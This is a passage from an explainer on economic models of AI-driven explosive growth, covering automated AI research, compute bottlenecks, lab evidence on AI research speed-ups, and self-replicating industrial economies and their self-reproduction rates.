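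If computers take over a little human work, so that the human share falls from 0.25 to 0.24 and the computer share rises from 0.02 to 0.03, computers add 0.27 per cent instead of 0.18, and the total passes 1 per cent. Each round of growth then produces a larger one, so growth accelerates without limit. Just before that point, with a human share of 0.241, output doubles every 13 months. In the main model, the same change would shorten the doubling time only from 16 years to 14.

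Such a sharp threshold depends on a very high value of ψ. An exponent of 0.89 means that the cost of a computer falls by 46 per cent each time experience doubles, by the standard conversion in *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017). Early studies of other products suggested a fall of about 20 per cent, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), and these studies probably overrepresented products that improved quickly. Nordhaus adds in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that estimates of learning are generally too high, because it is hard to separate the effect of experience from progress that would have happened anyway.

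With a fall of 20 per cent per doubling, which is a more ordinary rate of learning, and Hanson's other numbers, the human share would have to drop to about 0.09 before steady growth became impossible. This threshold comes much later, but automating all the work would still cross it.

### Computers that appear at once and sell at cost

Hanson assumes that computers never wear out, but this matters little to the main results. If a constant fraction of computers wore out each year, their rent would be higher, and therefore so would the level of wages, but the steady rates at which output grows and wages fall would not change.

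The assumption that factories can produce any number of computers instantly matters more. The model requires the stock of computers to grow by 80 per cent a year, but real factories take time to build. Delay is also expensive when growth is fast. At 47 per cent interest, continuously compounded, a dollar spent on a computer a year before it starts work costs the buyer $1.60.

Instant production also rules out a shortage. Hanson calls P a price but notes that it is really a cost, so buyers never pay more for a computer than it costs to make, however many they want. If factories could not keep up with demand, buyers would bid rents above the level set by that cost. Workers whom those computers could replace would gain too, because their wages would stay as high as the rent until the shortage ended.

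## When better AI and better chips make growth accelerate

In Hanson's main model, computers get cheaper on a fixed timetable, no matter how many are in use. If AI takes over the research that improves software and chips, progress speeds up as the number of AI researchers grows. But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Growth accelerates only if AI research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

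### When ideas get harder to find

Let S be the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, which rises as software improves. Economists often describe this kind of progress with the equation

dS/dt = R × S^(1−b)

where R is research effort and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate of S is then R/S^b. When b is 1, software that is twice as good needs twice as much research to keep improving at the same percentage rate, so a team of fixed size takes twice as long over each doubling as over the one before.

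Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed set of chips. Software that is twice as good lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(1−b). This is the explosive equation from the first section, with φ equal to 1 − b. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| b | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Growth |
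|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | Explosive |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady |
| 1.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | Fading |

When b is 0.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months.

Researchers usually report 1/b, which they call r. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, and growth accelerates if r is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. The 2025 note on feedback loops by Davidson and colleagues cites a wider range, 0.5 to 2, which allows for limits on the computing power for experiments. At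 the bottom of that range, progress would slow down even if AI did all the work.

### Four ways for AI to produce more AI

AI can also improve chips and help to pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model. In the model, AI labour is the amount of hardware multiplied by the quality of its software. Hardware is capital that builds up as people invest, and each dollar buys more computing capacity as chip technology improves. Research fields form an "innovation network", because progress in one provides more AI labour for the others.

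Growth becomes explosive when

f_Y + f_S/b_S + f_H/b_H + f_A/((1−a)b_A) > 1

Each f is AI's share of the work in one part of the economy: producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or research on all other technology (A). Each b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in the corresponding field, and 1 − a is the labour share.

To see where the terms come from, suppose the economy gets 1 per cent more AI labour. If AI does a tenth of the work of producing goods, output rises by 0.1 per cent once ordinary machines have kept pace, and the extra income buys 0.1 per cent more hardware. Software research effort rises by f_S per cent, which is enough to maintain the old rate of progress when software is f_S/b_S per cent better. That improvement in software increases AI labour by the same f_S/b_S per cent. Chip research works the same way, except that the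 gain is more computing capacity per dollar.

Progress in other technology raises output, some of which is invested in more ordinary machines, and these raise output again. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1 per cent improvement in technology therefore raises output by 1.67 per cent (1/0.6). This feedback is why the last term contains 1 − a.

If the four gains add up to more than 1 per cent, each increase in AI labour leads to a larger one, as in Hanson's model of learning from experience. The paper's values are 1 for b_S, 0.2 for b_H and 3.1 for b_A. The table shows how much each 1 per cent of extra AI labour adds in the next round if AI does all the work in one area.

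| Area | Further gain in AI labour | Share AI must do for explosive growth from this area alone |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1% | 100% |
| Software research | 1% | 100% |
| Chip research | 5% | 20% |
| Other research | 0.54% | Not possible |

If AI does the same share of the work in all four areas, the gains add up to 7.54 times that share, so growth becomes explosive once the share passes 1/7.54, or 13 per cent. If AI works only in software and chip research, the threshold is 1/6, or 17 per cent. If AI does no chip research, it would have to do 39 per cent of the work in the other three areas for growth to become explosive.

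A share of 13 per cent requires each doubling of AI labour to increase a field's total effective labour by about 9 per cent. A coding tool that saves engineers 13 per cent of their day does not meet this requirement if a second copy would save them no more time.

The formula also implies an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so more work on the tasks AI can do partly makes up for the tasks it cannot. If the elasticity is lower, the work left to people increasingly limits output, and automating a fixed share of tasks is never enough to make growth explosive. That can still happen in the model, but only if AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough.

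### Chip research and the price of computing

Chip research has the largest effect because extra research on chips has produced unusually large improvements. Each 1 per cent of progress in chips takes only 0.2 per cent more research effort (b_H = 0.2), so effort has to grow by just 7 per cent a year to keep chips improving at 35 per cent a year, the rate in Hanson's model. Other technology takes 3.1 per cent more effort for each 1 per cent of progress (b_A = 3.1).

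Chips may become harder to improve than they were in the past. A b_H of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 5, which is also what Davidson and colleagues give for recent hardware research in their 2025 note. They lower this to about 4 after several adjustments, including one for running out of the easiest improvements, and they acknowledge that experts think today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. The next table shows how much more of the work AI would have to do if chips became harder to improve.

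| b_H | Same share of all work | Software and chip research only | Chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |

Better chip technology lowers the price of a unit of computing proportionally, as long as chips sell for what they cost to make. In the network model, how fast this price falls depends on how much AI labour goes into chip research, and during explosive growth the price falls faster and faster.

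Faster chip research raises the rent on computing at first and lowers it later, even if factories can make as many chips as anyone wants. Suppose the $30,000 chip from earlier has interest at 5 per cent and wear at 10 per cent. If a dollar buys twice as much computing each year, the chip loses half its value in a year and costs $19,500 to use that year. If AI speeds up research so much that a dollar buys four times as much computing each year, the chip loses three quarters of its value and costs $27,000 to use. A year later, the same amount of computing rents for $6,750 a year, compared with $9,750 at the slower pace.

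### A singularity in six years

Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work everywhere else. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, with infinite output, within about six years.

In the condition for accelerating growth, software research contributes 1, goods 0.05, chip research 0.25 and other research 0.03, a total of 1.33. Growth accelerates when the total is above 1, so software research alone would produce steady growth. The other three terms add 0.33, about three quarters of which comes from AI's 5 per cent share of chip research.

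A modest increase in b_S, from 1 to 1.5, removes the singularity, because software research then contributes only 0.67 and the total drops to 0.99. A b_S of 1.5 corresponds to an r of 0.67, which is within the 2025 note's range of 0.5 to 2.

The six-year figure depends on more than the condition, which determines whether growth accelerates but not how quickly. A total of 1.01 would meet the condition, but growth would accelerate very slowly. The simulation follows recent trends in AI progress and starts from complete automation of software research, which no laboratory has achieved. It also assumes that the b values stay the same however far technology advances, and that money spent on hardware becomes working hardware without the years it takes to build a chip factory. The result means only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the equations stopped it.

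### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already helps research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the staff and computing devoted to research have also roughly tripled. Each doubling of research effort has therefore doubled algorithms' efficiency, which is an r of 1. Doubling that efficiency, like doubling the computing used in training, raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For progress to continue at the same rate with the same people and chips, those 4.5 points must double the productivity of research, which is about 15 per cent per point, continuously compounded. Claude Opus 4.8,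 for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain has been around 9 per cent per point, compounded. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain. At 9 per cent per point, doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes research only about 50 per cent more productive, and the next doubling takes longer than the last.

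The paper calls the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One of the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other numbers unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the average gain of 9 per cent per point would exceed it.

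This is consistent with the six-year simulation, which starts from complete automation of software research and adds the effects of better chips and higher output. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe an acceleration that might hardly affect the economy. AI could improve rapidly at work such as optimising algorithms, where a program can quickly check the result, but much more slowly at the messier tasks that make up most jobs.

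### Whether AI researchers can do without more chips

A laboratory needs chips for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. If ten times as many researchers share the same chips for experiments, most of them may have to wait.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computing in AI research, using data on staff, pay and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that when computing became 1 per cent cheaper relative to pay, the companies used about 2.6 per cent more of it per employee. Their second model gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace computing at all.

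Suppose labour and computing start with equal weight, and AI multiplies the number of researchers by ten while the chips stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 2.58, effective research effort rises 4.6-fold, because researchers can choose and design their experiments more carefully. If the elasticity is zero, effort does not rise at all, and an explosion from software alone would require progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

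The two models use different units of computing. The first uses calculations, which have become much cheaper. The second uses experiments close to the size of the largest AI models. Those AI models have grown so quickly that one such experiment has become more expensive, even relative to researchers' pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that they could not replace the experiments with more staff.

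The data are too thin to settle which model is right. There are 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The second model therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 per cent of research and development computing going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

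### More AI researchers and better ones

Even with enough chips for experiments, a million AI researchers would make little progress if none of them could do an essential part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Improving efficiency alone makes people the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of computing over more and more tasks.

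An explosion requires a return, in the same sense as r, above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. The estimate for capability, 3.45, relies on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. These tests show that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before, and attributes a little under half of the trend to better software.

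Both estimates pass the test, the first only narrowly. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from the ranges in the published evidence, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges come from noisy data on past progress. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of cases. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so it cannot help us choose between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

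### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The most direct evidence comes from companies that use AI in their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October AI agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

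A researcher who gives agents 100 of the shorter tasks still has to do the 54 that they fail. This makes the researcher at best 1.85 times as productive on these tasks, not counting time spent checking the agents' work. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) includes OpenAI's caveat that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. The figures also leave out work that nobody gives to agents, such as deciding which ideas are worth testing. People still came up with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models.

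OpenAI researchers' valuation of their agents suggests a smaller gain than Anthropic's fourfold figure. The researchers said what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answers were 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing. If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are only a rough guide.

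Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This share may not equal f_S in the network condition, because completing a quarter of today's work does not show that doubling the amount of AI would keep raising output in the way f_S requires. If the share is used as f_S, AI would still have to do about 15 per cent of chip research before growth became explosive.

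METR has tested how quickly returns diminish as AI agents do more work. It had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model and compared the cost of their gains with that of human volunteers, who needed about $2,500 of work for each 1 per cent improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents were better value than the volunteers only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The best performers were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken.

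These figures don't measure how fast AI itself is improving. According to the Russian article, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The speed-up from 14 to 16.4 points is modest compared with the growth in agents' work, and the two figures cover different periods.

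A steeper acceleration appears in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. The loss started falling much faster in 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027*.

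The speed-up stands out partly because the loss had fallen so slowly before. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. Such reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss, as Mint notes in *Explained*. Some of the recent drop could also be an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI used a small sample of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces.

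The loss also doesn't show how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The part that comes from buying more computing can continue only as fast as manufacturers supply the chips.

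## How fast factories, robots and power plants can reproduce themselves

An economy in which machines did all the work could grow by reinvesting its profits, even if software and chips stopped improving. Its growth rate would depend on how fast robots, factories and power plants could produce more of themselves. Trammell and Korinek conclude that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not.

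### An economy of robots and machine tools

In a simple model, an economy makes only robots and machine tools (machines that cut metal parts). A robot with two machine tools can build one new robot a year. A robot with only hand tools can build one machine tool a year. Nothing wears out, and nobody consumes anything.

Suppose an economy starts with 100 robots and 100 machine tools. Fifty robots use all the machine tools to build 50 more robots, and the other 50 robots build 50 machine tools. After a year there are 150 of each, and the process can repeat. This economy's self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which its capital can grow if it reinvests everything, is 50 per cent a year. Economists also call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

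An economy with the wrong mix of goods grows more slowly at first. With 100 robots but only 20 machine tools, ten robots can build robots and the other 90 have to build machine tools. After a year there are 110 of each. The number of robots has grown by only 10 per cent, but the mix is now right, and both stocks can grow by 50 per cent a year from then on. The number of robots takes about two and a half years to double the first time and 1.7 years the second time.

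### Calculating the rate for a real economy

Real factories use thousands of goods. Input-output tables list what every industry buys from every other, such as how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

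Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated the self-reproduction rate of the American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). The calculation uses 398 industries from the 2017 tables. It assumes that machines can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same. The industries' output must then satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

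Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment. B is the stock of equipment and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new equipment and buildings the industries need to grow at rate g. The equation has no term for consumption. The self-reproduction rate is the value of g that solves the equation when every industry grows at the same rate.

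If labour were free, the continuously compounded growth rate, g, would be 0.61 a year, and output would double in 1.1 years. Machine labour has a cost, so Binder adds robots and servers to the tables. The robot is a mass-produced $30,000 humanoid with much the same parts as a car. If it works around the clock and its work is worth $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

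Every machine worker also needs computing. A server with eight accelerators costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, as Binder assumes, one server can replace about 130 workers, since people work only about 2,000 hours a year. Binder puts the payback time at about a week. At $70,000 a year per worker, the pay used elsewhere in the study, the payback time is closer to two and a half weeks, but the difference hardly affects growth.

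With these costs, the self-reproduction rate is 0.56 a year if factories use their equipment as much as they do now, and output doubles every 1.2 years. At emergency use, with plants running around the clock as in a war except for maintenance, the rate is 0.79 and output doubles in under 11 months. Replacing labour slows growth so little because robot factories and data centres make up only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the rate would fall to 0.33 at current use and 0.46 at emergency use.

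The amount of computing is the less certain of the two. The estimate of how much computing a brain does comes from a range that spans four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were a hundred times the central figure, a server would replace only one or two people and take nearly five years to pay for itself.

The result doesn't depend much on using American data. With coarser tables and free labour, the American rate is 0.54, and rates for other rich countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. This range excludes Britain and Ireland, where the data are unreliable.

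### Ore, oil and the time it takes to build

Mining, construction delays and consumption all slow growth. The table adds them one at a time.

| Yearly growth rate | Equipment used as now | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and servers replace labour | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
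| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

As miners use up the best ore, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would require mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that after such a doubling, each tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment as it does today, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times the size of today's. Even so, a tenfold increase in the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower the 0.79 rate only to 0.77. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring.

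Oil is a greater problem, because users burn most of it. The world has already extracted about half of the oil it can recover, and some 1,500 billion barrels remain. Building a second copy of today's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times as large would need more oil than remains. Long before that, producers would have to turn to more expensive sources. Middle Eastern onshore oil breaks even at $27 a barrel, oil sands at $65 and Arctic oil at $90. If oil and gas production needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58.

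Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With 2030 costs and emergency use, an economy running entirely on nuclear power would grow at 0.50, and one running on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45. These rates don't yet include delays or consumption, so the third row of the table is optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply.

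Unfinished buildings tie up steel and concrete without producing anything. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials wait about half the construction time on average, because builders add some of them only at the end. The table uses an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If the average wait for structures were two years, the 0.79 rate would fall to 0.49 even with no delay for equipment.

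The bottom row depends on how much people choose to save. It corresponds to an impatience of about 10 per cent a year and a σ of about 0.67 in the Ramsey rule. Binder argues that competition could push saving higher. If two equal countries can each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, and one does so while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years.

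### Which capital goods become dear

Binder gives the output of each industry in today's dollars and warns that relative prices would shift substantially. In the economy of robots and machine tools, for example, a robot has to be worth two machine tools, because only then do building robots and building machine tools earn the same return. Building robots uses a robot and two machine tools, together worth four machine tools, and yields a robot worth two, a return of 50 per cent. Building machine tools uses a robot worth two machine tools and yields one, also a return of 50 per cent. If a robot were worth three machine tools, building robots would return 60 per cent and building machine tools only 33, so owners would switch to building robots until the price of robots fell.

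The interest rate therefore equals the growth rate if owners reinvest everything. If they consumed half the output, growth would drop to 25 per cent a year, but a robot would still return 50 per cent. In the emergency column above, people's consumption lowers growth from 59 to 32 per cent, while the interest rate stays near 59 per cent.

A high interest rate raises the price of goods that need a lot of capital relative to those that need little. Suppose two goods each sell for $1 when the interest rate is 5 per cent and capital wears out at 5 per cent a year. One needs $1 of capital per dollar of yearly output, so capital accounts for 10 cents of its price and other inputs for 90 cents. The other needs $4 of capital, so capital accounts for 40 cents of its price. The table shows what happens if the interest rate rises to 79 per cent and the price of everything they use stays the same. It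 also includes electricity, because the current American grid uses about $7.60 of capital per dollar of yearly output.

| Capital per $1 of yearly output | Price at 5% interest | Price at 79% interest |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.00 | $1.74 |
| $4 | $1.00 | $3.96 |
| $7.60 (electricity) | $1.00 | $6.62 |

The second good now costs 2.3 times as much as the first, even though producers still know how to make it and no material has run out. A full calculation would also include changes in input prices. A good that needs little equipment of its own may still use a lot of electricity, which would narrow the gap.

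Goods that take a long time to build also become relatively expensive. If a factory takes six months to build, its materials are tied up for about three months on average before it is finished, and at 79 per cent interest this adds 22 per cent to their cost. For a two-year project the average is a year, which adds 120 per cent. At 5 per cent interest, the same delays add only about 1 and 5 per cent.

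At 79 per cent interest, Binder's $425,000 server would cost $336,000 a year in interest alone. That is about $6 for each hour that one of its chips is in use, while the study assumes that such chips now rent for $2.50 an hour. The interest would still be only about $2,600 a year for each of the 130 workers the server replaces. A $30,000 robot that wears by 10 per cent a year would cost $4,500 a year to use at present, but $26,700 at the higher interest rate, which is about a tenth of the value of its work.

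Binder expects goods to become "exponentially cheap" once machines produce everything. With fixed production methods, manufactured goods would get cheaper relative to things that factories can't produce, such as land or a live performance by a human singer. Their prices relative to each other wouldn't change. In the simple economy, a robot would always be worth two machine tools, however many of both there were. For robots to keep getting cheaper relative to steel, manufacturers would have to find better ways of making them.

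### Why the first doubling takes longest

The American economy's mix of industries is far from the one that would grow fastest. Reaching that mix would mean raising machinery from 1.1 to 17 per cent of output, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Binder modelled this change with a simplified set of 71 industries, keeping consumption at its present level.

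In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries are so small that the rest of the economy can easily divert enough materials and equipment to them. Energy output grows more slowly because energy is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less to divert from elsewhere, and because power plants need a lot of capital. The table shows how long each doubling of energy output takes if construction is instantaneous.

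| Doubling of energy output | Equipment used as now | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Second | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Third | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

The second doubling is faster because industry has by then built up the machinery and metal production it lacked, so it can grow at close to its self-reproduction rate. The same happens in the economy that started with too few machine tools.

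Realistic construction delays lengthen the first doubling at emergency use from 2.4 years to about four. With a half-year delay and half of all income saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Saving more than about 70 per cent of income barely helps, because the machinery industry can't expand any faster. Demolishing offices and shops for their materials would speed this up by a few months at most.

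The size of the initial investment also matters less than the self-reproduction rate. In a simpler model, investors put a fraction of national income into a separate robot economy, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 per cent of income, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1 per cent.

According to Binder, physical goods would become more expensive at the start of such a boom, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and more people might work in factories for a while. Machinery prices would probably be the first to rise, because the boom needs so much more machinery, and among the first to fall, because machinery production can double in months. Electricity could stay scarce for several years. Even after the shortage ended, high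 interest rates would keep electricity more expensive relative to machinery than it is today.

All of this assumes that machines can do every job in production. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow about twentyfold before the economy ran out of workers, because people could leave the rest to machines. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder does not estimate when AI might be able to do all this work, and says it could be in 2030 or 2050.

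### Older methods, lighter machines and faster power plants

Managers chose the production methods of 2017 when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. In a later part of the series, Binder lets industries change their methods, using only existing or past technology. Robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8 per cent of today's wage, so methods that use more labour and less equipment would become attractive again. Since 1947, American factories have replaced workers with more machinery, which has more than halved the rate at which industry could reproduce itself if labour were free.

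Firms could also do without offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, and build lighter equipment that wears out sooner. Suppose the good that needs $4 of capital could be made with $3 of lighter equipment that wears out at 10 per cent a year instead of 5. At 5 per cent interest, the good would cost $1.05 instead of $1, so nobody would make it that way today. At 79 per cent interest, it would cost $3.27 instead of $3.96. Such design changes would partly offset the rise in the relative price of capital-heavy goods.

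With all these changes, Binder's central estimate is a self-reproduction rate between 1 and 2 a year, so output doubles every four to eight months. The savings from removing offices are fairly secure, but those from lighter equipment are much less so, because the AI model Claude estimated how light each kind could be, and no measurements support its estimates.

Electricity becomes a tighter limit as everything else speeds up. Industries can be compared by how long each would take to produce enough of its own output to replace its capital, counting what its suppliers use. With solar panels supplying all electricity, this would take 1.6 years for power generation, four weeks for machine tools and ten days for computing. The growth rate with current energy sources is 1.15, and free energy would raise it only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit it.

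Today's solar panels are heavy partly because they have to last for decades. Binder considers a thin plastic solar film, rolled out across the ground, that would last only a year. Including storage, 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines and the factories that make the equipment, such a system could double in about two weeks. It depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce at scale. The two-week limit also applies only to energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips might take longer to reproduce because their supply chains are longer. If the system worked, electricity would require far less capital, so high interest rates would no longer make it expensive.

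### How soon factories could make the robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar divide AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace those workers, and robot factories double about once a year. In the third, microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

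The yearly doubling in the second stage closely matches Binder's rates, but the first stage is harder to reconcile with them. In Binder's model, energy output takes about five years to rise eightfold even when robots do all the work around the clock, so a tenfold rise in output with human workers would also require much better production methods.

The second stage needs many robots, and few exist. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but from a very small base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Production of industrial robot arms, a more mature industry that makes 570,000 units a year, has been doubling every eight years.

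Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate how much faster output could grow if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. American output of fighter planes grew by 25 per cent a year before the Second World War, then nearly tripled each year. Across the most comparable cases, the ratio of one year's output to the previous year's rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. On that basis, production of drones, robot arms and other established types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months.

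Building new factories would delay production by six to nine months in China at best, and by two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Most components for humanoids are plentiful, but the supply of reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, is limited. Current world production of reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

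Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use after four years, which is close to the plausible range. Denain and Rivière's Epoch AI estimate assumes that people still run the factories, so production could accelerate later as robots took over. But Binder's model has hundreds of millions of robots by the eighth year, and wartime production offers little evidence about growth that continues for so long.

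Robots can get much cheaper as production grows. Chinese manufacturers sell basic four-legged robots for about $1,600, and have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent. A shortage of reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints, could interrupt the fall in prices. If factories could make only 500,000 humanoids, and each did $260,000 of work a year, buyers would pay far more than $30,000 for one.

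### Chip making inside a broad industry

Advanced chips may be harder to scale up than gearboxes. A reader of Binder's series argued that leading-edge chip making could be the main limit on doubling the economy's capital, because it is extremely complex and has long lead times that more money might not shorten. Input-output tables average over whole industries, so they can hide a shortage of one essential machine, such as the kind that prints the finest circuits.

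*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* makes a stronger case against this route to rapid growth, suggesting that faster chip production might contribute less than 1 per cent of the growth in AI's abilities. Its author expects to be wrong about specific timelines, because chip companies keep much of the relevant information secret.

Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. Manufacturers might struggle to produce more of the most advanced printing machines but could still make more of the older kinds of chip. Binder accepted that a broader industry could contain a hidden bottleneck and had not examined the question in detail.

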